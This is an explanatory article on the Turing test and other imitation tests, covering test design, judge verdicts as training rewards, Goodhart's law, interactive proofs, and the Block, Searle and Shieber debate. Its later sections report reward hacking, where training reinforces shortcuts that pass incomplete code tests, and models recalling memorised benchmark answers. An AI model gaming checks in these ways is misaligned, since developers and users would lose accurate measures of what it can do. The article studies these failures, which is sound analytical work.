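# Imitation Tests of Machine Intelligence as Evaluations and Training Targets

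## What is an imitation test, and how can it become a target?

A system passes an imitation test if a judge cannot reliably tell it apart from whatever it imitates. In the best-known example, the Turing test, named after the mathematician Alan Turing, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to work out which is which. Philosophers have argued since 1950 over whether a computer that passes must be intelligent. Programmers have built chatbots to win contests modelled on the test, and researchers have trained language models (programs that write text by predicting how a passage continues) using a judge's verdicts as the training signal. A pass may not mean the same thing in all of these cases, because a system built or trained to pass may have gained little besides the ability to do so.

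### Turing's game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and must decide which one is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help the interrogator answer correctly. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He meant this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

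The interrogator may raise any subject, and Turing's sample questions include a sum, a chess problem and a request for a sonnet. The sample answer to the sum (34957 plus 70764) comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred. Turing later explains that a machine programmed for the game would make such mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

Turing changed the set-up two years later in a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. A jury replaces the lone interrogator and questions one hidden party at a time. It does this "quite a number of times", and sometimes the hidden party really is a man. The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury. Turing had already described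 a similar one-partner arrangement in his 1948 report on machine intelligence. As Proudfoot recounts in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, the report describes a chess player who faces a single unseen opponent, either another person or a set of written rules that an operator works through by hand. The player may find it hard to tell which.

The 1950 paper also contains a prediction that readers have often mistaken for the rules of the test. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. He was predicting the progress of programming, and he did not write that a machine at that level has passed or that five minutes is long enough to find out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the percentage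 and the time are adjustable parameters of the test. In 2014, the confusion led people to claim that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed because it fooled 33 per cent of the judges in a competition, slightly more than the 30 per cent that the prediction implies.

Turing's later forecast also counts against the idea of a pass mark. Asked on the radio in 1952 when a machine would stand a chance with no questions barred, he answered "at least 100 years", as Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. The two forecasts are easier to reconcile if the five-minute level was only a milestone on the way to a pass, though he may have grown more cautious in the two years between them.

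### What a test has to fix

Anyone running an imitation test has to choose the target of imitation, the judge, the channel, the length, the number of trials and the criterion for passing. Turing left several of these choices open.

The target of imitation is the person, population or model that the system must be mistaken for. In Turing's game the target is a human being. Proudfoot (2024) notes in *The Turing Test* that a tester can make the machine's task harder or easier by choosing human players of a different age or linguistic ability. The target can also be a machine. Turing pointed out that a digital computer with enough speed and storage could mimic any other machine that moves between distinct states, and that an interrogator comparing the two could not tell them apart.

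Turing made his prediction about an "average" interrogator, and he later asked for jurors who were not experts on machines. What the judge knows beforehand also matters, because fooling people who suspect nothing is a weaker result than fooling a judge who knows that a machine is taking part and is looking for it. The judge can also be a computer, as in a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to check that a visitor is a person and keep automated visitors out.

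The channel determines which differences the judge can notice. Turing chose a teleprinter so that the judge could not decide by voice or appearance, and the 1948 chess version conveyed only moves. Shieber (2004) describes a proposal by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad to widen the channel so that the judge may also see, hear and touch the candidate. A longer conversation also gives the judge more chances to catch a mistake. Turing set no duration, and Proudfoot observes that he did not even say there had to be one.

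The number of trials matters because a judge who guesses blindly is right half the time, so a single verdict proves nothing. Shieber has the judge repeat the exercise many times and counts the machine as passing if the judge does no better than chance. The rule is sensible, but it makes the test easier to pass when there are fewer trials. Suppose the tester runs ten trials and fails the machine only if the judge gets at least nine right, which blind guessing would achieve in about one such test in a hundred. A judge who can tell the machine from a person 70 per cent of the time would get nine or more right in only about 15 tests in a hundred, so the machine would pass the other 85. With a hundred trials, the same judge would get about 70 right, which blind guessing would almost never achieve.

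The usual raw measure of success is the win rate, the share of trials in which the judge takes the imitator for the target. Commentators disagree about how high it must be. Some adopt the numbers in Turing's prediction, so that a win rate of 30 per cent is enough, and others require the machine to do better than chance at passing for the human. Jack Copeland, introducing Turing's paper in the collection *The Essential Turing* (2004), argues for a third standard, based on the game with the man and the woman. On this reading, the machine does well if interrogators are wrong about it as often as they are wrong about the man. If men deceived interrogators in 40 per cent of games, the machine would have to do so in 40 per cent as well. This reading has better support in the text, because Turing makes the same comparison in his replacement question. In practice few people remember it, and testers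 decide for themselves what counts as passing.

### One partner or two

Whether a win rate of 50 per cent should count as a pass, as most readers would assume, depends on how many partners the judge has.

In the three-party form, the judge questions a person and a machine side by side and must say which is which. A judge who cannot tell them apart will pick the machine as the human half the time. A rate below 50 per cent means that the judge has noticed some difference and interpreted it correctly. If the rate is higher, the judge has also noticed a difference but has mistaken it for a sign that the machine is the human. The rate also depends on the human partner, since a machine will win more often against a person who gives dull or evasive answers.

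In the two-party form, the judge meets one unknown partner and says "human" or "machine". The judge does not have to give the two verdicts equally often, so a trusting judge may call nearly everyone human and a suspicious one may call nearly everyone a machine. Turing said in 1952 that jurors who feared the embarrassment of being fooled might say "machine" every time "without proper consideration". The machine's win rate would then be zero, however good its imitation.

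The remedy is to include real people, as Turing did, and compare their results with the machines'. Let *m* be the share of machines that the judge takes for human (the win rate) and *h* the share of humans that the judge takes for human. If machines and humans appear equally often, the judge is right in (*h* + 1 − *m*)/2 of the trials, which is one half whenever *h* and *m* are equal. The table shows how much the judge's accuracy can vary when the two-party win rate is 50 per cent.

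| Machines taken for human (*m*) | Humans taken for human (*h*) | Judge right overall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | 45% |

In the top row, the judge distinguishes machines from people about as well as Turing predicted the average interrogator would in 2000. In the middle row, the judge cannot distinguish them, and in the bottom row, the machines pass for human more often than the humans do. A two-party win rate is therefore almost impossible to interpret without the corresponding figure for real people. The three-party form avoids this problem and also lets the judge ask both partners the same question and compare their answers.

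### Evidence, goal and reward

Two testers can make the same choices about all six parts and still use the test for different purposes. The first purpose is to gather evidence about a system that its makers built for something else. Turing likened the one-partner game to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Such an examination is informative largely because the candidate has not prepared for those particular questions. Similarly, a company might develop a language model to answer questions and write code, and judges might later take it for a person. Since nobody developed the model to convince those judges, their verdict reflects abilities, or habits of speech, that it acquired for other reasons.

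Designers can also make passing the test their goal. Shieber cites the computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg, who defines artificial intelligence as the enterprise of constructing a system that can reliably pass the Turing test. Designers who adopt this goal will study how judges identified the last version as a machine, then fix the fault that gave it away. Some fixes will require a better command of language, but others, such as delaying each reply or adding a few typing errors, only make the system resemble a person more closely.

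Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, argues that Turing did not intend the test as a goal of this kind, and that a machine qualifies for it only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. He cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing said it would be "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it produced a form its teachers had intended all along. He also points to Turing's expectation that a machine that had learned from experience would show human fallibility without special coaching. Other remarks by Turing point the other way. His machine introduces arithmetical mistakes to confuse the interrogator, he described the problem as finding out how to programme machines "to play the game", and on the radio he permitted "all sorts of tricks". Gonçalves is probably right that Turing hoped for a machine that learned its way to success, but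 it is harder to find in Turing's writings a rule that disqualifies a machine engineered to pass.

The remaining use is as a reward, a number that an algorithm computes repeatedly during training. Rewards are used in reinforcement learning, where a model produces an answer and some procedure scores it. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal settings so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less so. The cycle repeats many thousands of times, and nobody has to show the model a correct answer. Turing outlined this idea in 1950. He described a "child-machine" in which a reward signal makes the events that led up to it more likely to recur and a punishment signal makes them less likely, and he regarded learning as a search for behaviour that "will satisfy the teacher". He also saw the drawback that, if the teacher has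 no other way to communicate, the pupil receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments.

This scheme can use a judge's verdict as the reward, giving the model 1 when the judge takes it for the target and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then the win rate, so an algorithm that raises the average reward also raises the win rate. Turing's drawback applies in full, since a single yes or no covers a whole conversation and does not identify which sentence gave the model away. Human judges are also slow. One person would need more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work, to judge a hundred thousand five-minute conversations.

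For that reason, researchers who train on verdicts usually use a learned judge, which is a model that does the judging. They can train one, called a discriminator, by showing it labelled samples from the target and the imitator until it can sort new ones. Or they can instruct an existing language model to judge. Either kind can return a degree of confidence, such as 0.8 that the author is human, which gives a finer-grained reward than a yes or no.

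Such a reward is highest for a model that the judge picks as human more often than it picks real people. In the three-party form, a perfect copy of a person would win only half the time. Training therefore pushes the model towards whatever sways this particular judge. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once it becomes a target. If a learned judge treats misspelt words as a sign of a human author, answers with misspellings will score higher and the algorithm will make them more frequent, whether or not the model has improved in any other respect.

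## How does certifying a property differ from giving evidence of it?

Some checks, unlike a judge's verdict, leave a system nothing to exploit. If a program gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, anyone can multiply them to confirm it, and no amount of training will make a wrong pair pass. Computer scientists have worked out what properties a check must have to hold up against someone determined to pass it. The standard is demanding, and many checks that people trust in practice don't meet it.

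### What a verifier guarantees

A verifier is a procedure whose acceptance guarantees that a candidate has some stated property, up to a known chance of error. The candidate comes from a prover, a person or machine whose aim is to get it accepted. In an interactive proof, the verifier puts random questions to the prover and decides on the basis of the answers. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, give the usual definition, which has two conditions:

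- Completeness: if the claim is true, some prover can make the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can make the verifier accept with probability above 1/3.

One of their examples concerns graphs, which are networks of numbered points with lines between them. Two graphs that look different may be the same network with the points renumbered. Suppose a prover claims that two large graphs are different networks, and the verifier lacks the computing power to check this alone. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles its numbering and asks the prover which graph it came from. If the graphs are different networks, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same network, the shuffled copy could equally have come from either, so any prover has to guess. A prover making a false claim therefore has a one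 in two chance of passing one round. Two rounds reduce the chance to one in four, which is within the limit, and twenty reduce it to less than one in a million.

Repetition also helps when true claims sometimes fail. The verifier runs the protocol many times and accepts the majority result. If true claims pass 2/3 of the time and false ones pass 1/3 of the time, the majority is wrong about 12 per cent of the time after 11 runs and less than once in 3,000 times after 101. Because the error shrinks so quickly, the exact limits hardly matter. Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, uses a version in which true claims always pass and false ones fail at least half the time.

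However, repeating a test only guards against a prover passing by luck. A prover who could see which graph the verifier had picked would answer correctly in all of a thousand rounds, whether or not the claim was true, so the questions have to be fresh and unpredictable.

The words "no prover" make soundness a much stronger condition than completeness, which needs only one prover who can succeed. Soundness must hold against every prover, including one with unlimited computing power built solely to deceive this verifier. Goldreich calls the underlying attitude distrustful, and remarks that a verifier who trusted the prover would need no proof. Trials alone cannot establish soundness, because even if 97 per cent of false claims have failed so far, a more skilful liar may later succeed. Proving soundness requires an argument about what any prover could do, which in the graph example is that the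 shuffled copy contains no clue.

### From factors to basketball players

Multiplying two proposed factors of 8,051 is about as strong as a check gets, since it involves no chance. The product is the same whether the person who supplied the factors calculated them, guessed them or copied them from a book. This makes the check hard to cheat, but it also means the check certifies only that these numbers are factors of 8,051, not that the person can factorise anything else.

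A program that checks formal proofs is nearly as strong. It reads a proof line by line and accepts only if each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. Goldreich treats written proofs as a special case of interactive proofs, with no interaction or randomness. If the checker has no bugs, acceptance guarantees that the theorem follows from the axioms. But someone has to translate the original question into formal language, and if the translation is wrong, even a flawless proof certifies the wrong statement.

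Programmers usually settle for testing, which means running a program on selected inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) describes a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester could try only a negligible fraction and might miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that programmers can use testing to reveal bugs, "but never to show their absence". The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* makes an exception for functions with so few inputs that a tester can try them all.

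Testing can also verify a weaker property, such as being right on more than 99 per cent of inputs. If the tester picks 300 inputs at random after the programmer has finished, a program that is wrong on at least 1 per cent of inputs has less than a 5 per cent chance of getting them all right. This guarantee disappears if the programmer knows the 300 inputs in advance, because a program that merely stores the 300 answers will pass. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) uses reasoning of this kind, as an analogy, to defend the Turing test.

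The weakest kind of check looks for a sign that tends to accompany the property. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, so this works better than choosing players at random, but it doesn't test whether they can play.

### How much a pass is worth

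A partial test, such as height for basketball ability, raises or lowers the probability that a candidate has a property without guaranteeing it. A pass multiplies the odds that the candidate has the property by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a candidate with the property passes divided by the probability that a candidate without it passes.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, 100 are capable, in whatever sense the tester cares about, and 900 are not. At first, 80 per cent of the capable systems and 4 per cent of the incapable ones pass the test. Then the makers of the incapable systems optimise them for the test, and these systems' pass rate rises to 60 per cent.

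| | Before optimisation | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Capable systems that pass (out of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Incapable systems that pass (out of 900) | 36 | 540 |
| Likelihood ratio | 20 | 1.33 |
| Probability that a passing system is capable | 69% | 13% |

Before optimisation, a pass raises the probability that a system is capable from 10 per cent to about 69 per cent. After optimisation, a pass raises it to only about 13 per cent, although the test and the capable systems have not changed. A failure also becomes less informative, lowering the probability to about 5 per cent instead of about 2 per cent.

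Work aimed at the test may also make some systems more capable, which the example leaves out. But even if half of all systems became capable, a pass at the new rates would raise the probability that a system is capable only from 50 to 57 per cent. Finding out whether the systems had improved would require evidence other than the test.

Completeness and soundness can be read as limits on the same two pass rates. If a protocol accepts true claims at least 2/3 of the time, given a competent prover, and false claims at most 1/3 of the time, then one accepted round has a likelihood ratio of at least 2. This is far weaker evidence than the partial test gave before optimisation, but a more cunning prover cannot push the ratio below 2, and the verifier can raise it by repeating the protocol. Repeating a partial test is less dependable. A second pass at the original rates would raise the probability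 of capability from 69 to about 98 per cent if the passes were independent. But if the incapable systems that pass do so because of some trick, they will pass again, and the tester will learn almost nothing new.

### Goodhart's law

The drop from 69 to 13 per cent is an example of Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people start using it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording about measures and targets. In the example, the regularity was that incapable systems rarely pass. It held while the makers of those systems had other aims, and stopped holding when they began building systems to pass the test.

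*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants. The regressional variant arises whenever the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. If a coach drafts the tallest applicants, they will play less well than their height suggested, because part of what made them tallest had nothing to do with skill. In the extremal variant, optimisation leads outside the range where the correlation held. A few typing errors may suggest a human author, but a message with an error in every word is unlike anything people normally write.

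In the causal variant, the sign does not cause the property. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models that learn to score answers, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a scoring model may learn to favour length. Selecting for high scores then yields longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial variant, someone or something deliberately games the measure. The researchers did not expect to see this in their experiments because the models were not powerful enough, and they cautioned that their results might no longer hold once models were.

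The harm from optimising a measure depends on how the measure differs from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the true goal and *ξ* is an error independent of *G*. They examine whether *M* and *G* are still correlated among the highest-scoring candidates. Under the weak form of Goodhart's law, the correlation falls towards zero, so further optimisation is useless. Under the strong form, the correlation becomes negative, so raising *M* further lowers *G*.

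Which form applies depends on how common very large errors are, because a candidate can reach the top by being excellent or by having an enormous error. If errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, enormous ones are so rare that the correlation disappears extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. Extreme values are much more common under a power law, and if the errors follow one with a thicker tail than the goal's, the top scores come mostly from error. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that even with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, it can be counterproductive to be more selective than taking the top 49 per cent. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. By their rough formula for normal errors, a correlation of 0.99 would allow selection down to about one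 candidate in 50 billion.

These figures assume that the best candidate is picked from an existing pool and that errors are independent of the goal. A measure is likely to be less reliable in training, which produces new candidates and steers them towards any error that raises their score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the error can depend on the goal, maximising the measure can in the worst case be infinitely harmful, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formal account that does not assume independence. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that Goodhart effects become more important as more optimisation power is applied to the measure, which is why they consider the problem especially critical for artificial intelligence.

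### Verifiable rewards

One response is to train only on tasks whose results a program can check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program determines the reward, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with a stored solution or running tests on code. This removes the judge, whom a model might win over through style alone. But the program does not necessarily verify the skill that the developers want. Comparing final answers ignores the reasoning, so a model receives the full reward even if two mistakes cancel out or it guesses correctly on a multiple-choice question.

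The tests used for code also have gaps. The clearest evidence comes from benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the existing code, and it succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests. Expert engineers screened the problems for bad tests in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit by the company, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems. The audit found that at least 59.4 per cent of those problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

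Most of the flaws were of two kinds. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. For instance, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which was not in the problem description, so valid solutions without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. Both are failures of completeness, because a good solution can have little chance of being accepted.

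The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly reported the 59.4 per cent as a share of the whole benchmark. It is a share of the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which were chosen because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. The flawed problems make up about 16 per cent of the full 500, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. This selection was also poorly suited to finding failures of soundness, because tests that let bad code through are more likely to turn up among the problems that models appear to solve.

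OpenAI did find a different reason to distrust successes, which is that models had memorised some of the answers. Its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve as written. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the model's written reasoning showed it had recalled from the software's release notes. GPT-5.2 and models from two other companies could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. Memorised code may work, in which case the tests should accept it. But the pass is then poor evidence that the model can repair a bug it has never seen, just as copying factors from a book is poor evidence of skill at factorising.

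OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder saw a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. OpenAI's next audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. This time the reviewers did find failures of soundness, because some tests covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes could pass. Human engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, while a review by AI agents under human supervision put the figure at 4.1 per cent.

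The scores are further evidence of the same problem. The best pass rate on the public set of 731 tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would reach only 70 per cent. The leading model must therefore have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the set, whether through lax tests, lucky guesses about hidden requirements or memory.

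These audits measured faults in benchmarks, not how often models exploit such faults during training. Still, the two kinds of fault should affect a model trained on similar tests differently. When tests reject correct code, the model misses a reward and learns more slowly, or learns to guess the tester's preferences. When tests accept incomplete code, training reinforces whatever shortcut passed. This is reward hacking, or raising the reward without improving the quality it was meant to track. Longer training gives the algorithm more chances to find such a shortcut, so a fault that affects few programs at the start can affect many by the end.

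### What a verifier of intelligence would need

People would have to agree on what intelligence is before they could build a verifier for it. Bradford and Wollowski (1994), in *A Formalization of the Turing Test*, get a precise result by treating intelligence as the power to solve computational problems. They show that the test can separate people from machines with arbitrarily high probability, assuming that human intelligence includes machine intelligence and that no bounded machine can simulate it. The result depends almost entirely on this assumption, which anyone who thinks machines can be intelligent will reject. The interrogator's best questions would also be mathematical problems so hard that very few real people could answer them.

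To certify a property, a test would also need a check tied to that property. Multiplication can check a factorisation because factors are, by definition, numbers that multiply to give the right product. No comparable procedure exists for conversation, where a question may have countless good replies and nobody has a list of them. The test relies instead on a judge's impression, which depends on tone and spelling as well as sense.

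The hardest requirement is soundness under optimisation, which means that every system without intelligence is likely to fail, even if its makers know the test and have trained it on millions of verdicts. The low pass rates of earlier chatbots do not establish this, because they reflect only what people had built by then. New questions would defeat a system that stores its answers, but they would do little against one that speaks in a way that makes judges trust whatever it says. Dijkstra's solution for programs was to reason about their internal structure instead of treating them as black boxes, but doing this for intelligence would require knowing which internal structures to look for.

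## Can passing an imitation test prove intelligence?

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, thinks the Turing test comes much closer to this standard than most philosophers suppose. He developed his argument in reply to the philosopher Ned Block, whose objection to the test he considers the best that anyone has made. Both start from the same short piece of reasoning:

- Premise 1: an agent that passes a Turing test gives a series of sensible replies to a series of remarks.
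- Premise 2: an agent that gives a series of sensible replies to a series of remarks is intelligent.
- Conclusion: an agent that passes a Turing test is intelligent.

"Sensible" here means whatever a judge would accept from a person, so nonsense counts as a sensible reply if the judge asks for it. An intelligent machine could still fail the test, so failing doesn't prove a lack of intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie, and so admits it is a machine when the judge asks.

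Philosophers have mostly attacked premise 2. Shieber explains the disagreement with two comparisons. Critics of the test think intelligence is like a cold, which has a hidden cause. A boy can cough and stay in bed without being ill, so it makes sense to say he is faking. Supporters think intelligence is like fluency in Italian. If someone has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour, it would be silly to say he is only pretending to be fluent, because being fluent just means speaking like that.

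Even supporters have to reword premise 2, because a monkey at a typewriter could, by an astronomically unlikely accident, produce an hour of good conversation. They can instead require a general capacity to reply sensibly to whatever the judge might type.

### Block's machine

Block objects that a machine could have this capacity and still be completely stupid. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the idea in their preface to *Automata Studies* (1956), noting that a designer could in principle store a response to every possible input. With a suitable dictionary of these responses, they wrote, the machine would satisfy Turing's definition without matching "our usual intuitive concept of thinking".

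In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described how to build a machine that could pass an hour-long imitation test by looking up its replies. The programmers list everything the judge could type first and write one sensible reply to each, perhaps by imagining what Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would say. They then list everything the judge could type after each reply, write replies to those, and continue until they have covered the full hour. The result is an enormous tree of possible conversations. During the test, the machine follows the branch that matches what the judge types and prints the reply it finds there.

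The machine doesn't depend on luck, and its makers can't have left out any question. A forum comment posted under the name NedBlock (2010) answers a reader who doubted that programmers could think of every theory a judge might bring up. They don't need to, because the list contains every sequence of letters and spaces that can be typed in the time allowed, including those that describe the theories. Yet the machine only looks things up. Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that whatever intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it.

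Nobody could build the table-lookup machine. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) estimated its size for a judge who types at most 500 characters at a time, mostly in common words. Such a judge could make about 10<sup>367</sup> different remarks at each turn, so fifty exchanges would require about 10<sup>18,350</sup> branches (McDermott gives 10<sup>17,500</sup>, an arithmetical error). For comparison, the observable universe has a volume of about 10<sup>185</sup> in the smallest units that physicists consider meaningful.

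Block foresaw that people would object to the size of his machine, and he considered adding a condition to the definition of intelligence to exclude machines like it. In Shieber's version of the condition, the agent must reply sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, which amounts to a ban on memorising the answers. Block thought that adding such a condition would concede his point, because it concerns the inside of the machine and he believed that a judge who sees only the conversation could not check it.

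### Searle's room

The philosopher John Searle had already objected to the test on different grounds in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by shape, copies out the ones the rules call for, and passes them back. If the rules are good enough, the people outside will think they are corresponding with a native speaker, although Searle understands no Chinese. He argued that a computer does nothing more than this when it runs a program, so running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

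A common reply is that Searle is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, he argued, and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply respond that his head might then contain a second train of thought, in Chinese, that he can't access.

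Searle's conclusion is much broader than Block's. Block objects to programs that work like a lookup table, and he leaves open that a program with richer processing might be intelligent. Searle's argument applies to every program, including a faithful simulation of a Chinese speaker's brain. Making the conversation longer or harder would not refute his argument, because he already assumes that the program converses perfectly.

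Shieber dismisses Searle's argument as resting on an article of faith "too woolly to argue against". That is unfair to Searle, whose thought experiment is meant to support the claim Shieber calls an article of faith. But anyone who accepts Searle's conclusion should also accept that no imitation test can prove a computer intelligent, so there is little point in improving the test to satisfy him. His objection matters less to people who define intelligence as the ability to answer questions and solve problems, since he never denied that the Chinese room could do that.

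### Sampling conversations

Shieber replies to Block with an analogy to the interactive proofs described in the previous section. He wants to show that a judge can establish from conversation alone that an agent has a general capacity to reply sensibly and isn't looking up its replies in a table.

Shieber uses a dartboard to illustrate how a test can give evidence of a general capacity. The board is black with one red region of unknown size. The whole board represents all the conversations a judge could have with the agent, and the red region represents those in which the agent would reply sensibly. If darts are equally likely to hit every point on the board and 75 out of 100 land in the red, the red region very probably covers more than half of the board, even though the darts touched only 100 points.

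The argument needs two thresholds. The lower one defines the capacity. An agent has it if it would reply sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations, including those that nobody ever tries. The definition allows some failures because people sometimes give strange answers too. The higher threshold is the pass mark. The judge picks *k* conversations uniformly at random and accepts the agent if it replies sensibly in more than three quarters of them.

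An agent without the capacity could still pass if the judge happened to pick conversations that suited it. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, gives an upper limit on the probability of this, using a standard result about random samples:

Probability of a false pass < *e*<sup>−*ck*</sup>, where *c* = (*t*<sub>s</sub> − *t*<sub>l</sub>)² / (2(1 − *t*<sub>l</sub>))

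The pass mark is *t*<sub>s</sub> and the lower threshold is *t*<sub>l</sub>. If *t*<sub>s</sub> is 3/4 and *t*<sub>l</sub> is 1/2, *c* is (1/4)² divided by 1, or 1/16, and the limit falls by a factor of ten for about every 37 extra conversations.

| Conversations (*k*) | Limit from the formula | Shieber's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 520 | 1 in 500 |
| 300 | 7 in 10<sup>9</sup> | 1 in 10<sup>10</sup> |
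| 1,000 | 7 in 10<sup>28</sup> | 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> |

Shieber's figure of 1 in 10<sup>10</sup> for 300 conversations is too low by a factor of about 70, and he repeats it in the longer paper of 2007. The formula gives that figure only at 369 conversations. Shieber also says that at his rate a tester could expect no false passes in a population the size of humanity. The correct limit would allow nearly 50 false passes among 6.6 billion, roughly the world population at the time. The error does not weaken the argument, because the formula's limit is much higher than it needs to be. Hoeffding's inequality, another standard result, gives a limit of *e*<sup>−*k*/8</sup> at these thresholds, which for 300 conversations is about 5 in 10<sup>17</sup>.

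The risk of rejecting a capable agent shrinks exponentially too, as long as the agent would score clearly above the pass mark. Shieber suggests that people might reply sensibly in 99 per cent of conversations.

Shieber is right that different thresholds would merely change the number of conversations required, but that number can become impractical. He mentions that some readers may prefer a lower threshold of 80 per cent, and that some intelligent people may manage only 85 per cent. With a pass mark halfway between these two figures, *c* drops from 1/16 to 1/640, and judges would need 40,000 conversations to get the limit that 1,000 gave before. Even at a minute each, they would take about four months of full-time work.

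### How long a table can last

When the judge picks conversations at random, a machine must be ready for at least half of everything the judge might type. A table of stored replies soon becomes too small as the conversation gets longer, because each extra bit of information in the judge's remarks doubles the number of possible conversations. Doubling the size of the table therefore covers only one more bit.

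Shieber then estimates the size of the largest possible table. Physicists doubt that anything can store information on a scale below about 10<sup>−35</sup> metres. If every cube with sides of that length held one bit, a cubic metre would hold 10<sup>105</sup> bits. Shieber puts the volume of the accessible universe at no more than 10<sup>79</sup> cubic metres, so it could hold at most 10<sup>184</sup> bits, which he rounds up to 10<sup>200</sup> to be safe.

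A table of 10<sup>200</sup> bits could cover about 670 bits of conversation, because 10<sup>200</sup> is roughly 2<sup>670</sup>. English carries only about one bit per character, since readers can usually guess the next letter. The table would therefore run out after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. It needs separate entries only for the different things the judge might say, so long replies from the machine might extend the conversation to a minute and a half. The result does not depend much on the physics. If the universe could hold 10<sup>1200</sup> bits, the table would last for about 800 words, or four minutes of speech.

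The universe-sized table would also be too slow, because a reply stored a billion light years away would take a billion years to arrive. Shieber (2014) accounts for this delay in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*. In a 30-second test, the machine cannot use storage more than 30 light-seconds away. He finds that this reduces the longest test a table could pass from about 37 seconds to about 27 seconds, or 90 words, regardless of the size of the universe. A more realistic limit on how densely matter can store information reduces it to 18 seconds. A table with a radius of one mile, holding a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, could only pass a test of less than six seconds.

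In the blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), which is about the paper, Shieber says that no memorising machine could pass a test of more than a few seconds. That is closer to the limit for the mile-sized machine than to the theoretical maximum of 27 seconds, but both limits are far too short for a serious test.

### Does impossibility matter?

Block could reply that his argument never required the machine to be possible. In 1981 he suggested that it might exist in a region where matter is infinitely divisible, but Shieber answers that the physical limit on information holds however finely matter divides. The 2010 forum comment concedes that the machine is impossible, but says this is all right "because the point is a conceptual one". If a machine could conceivably pass the test without intelligence, then passing is not the same thing as being intelligent.

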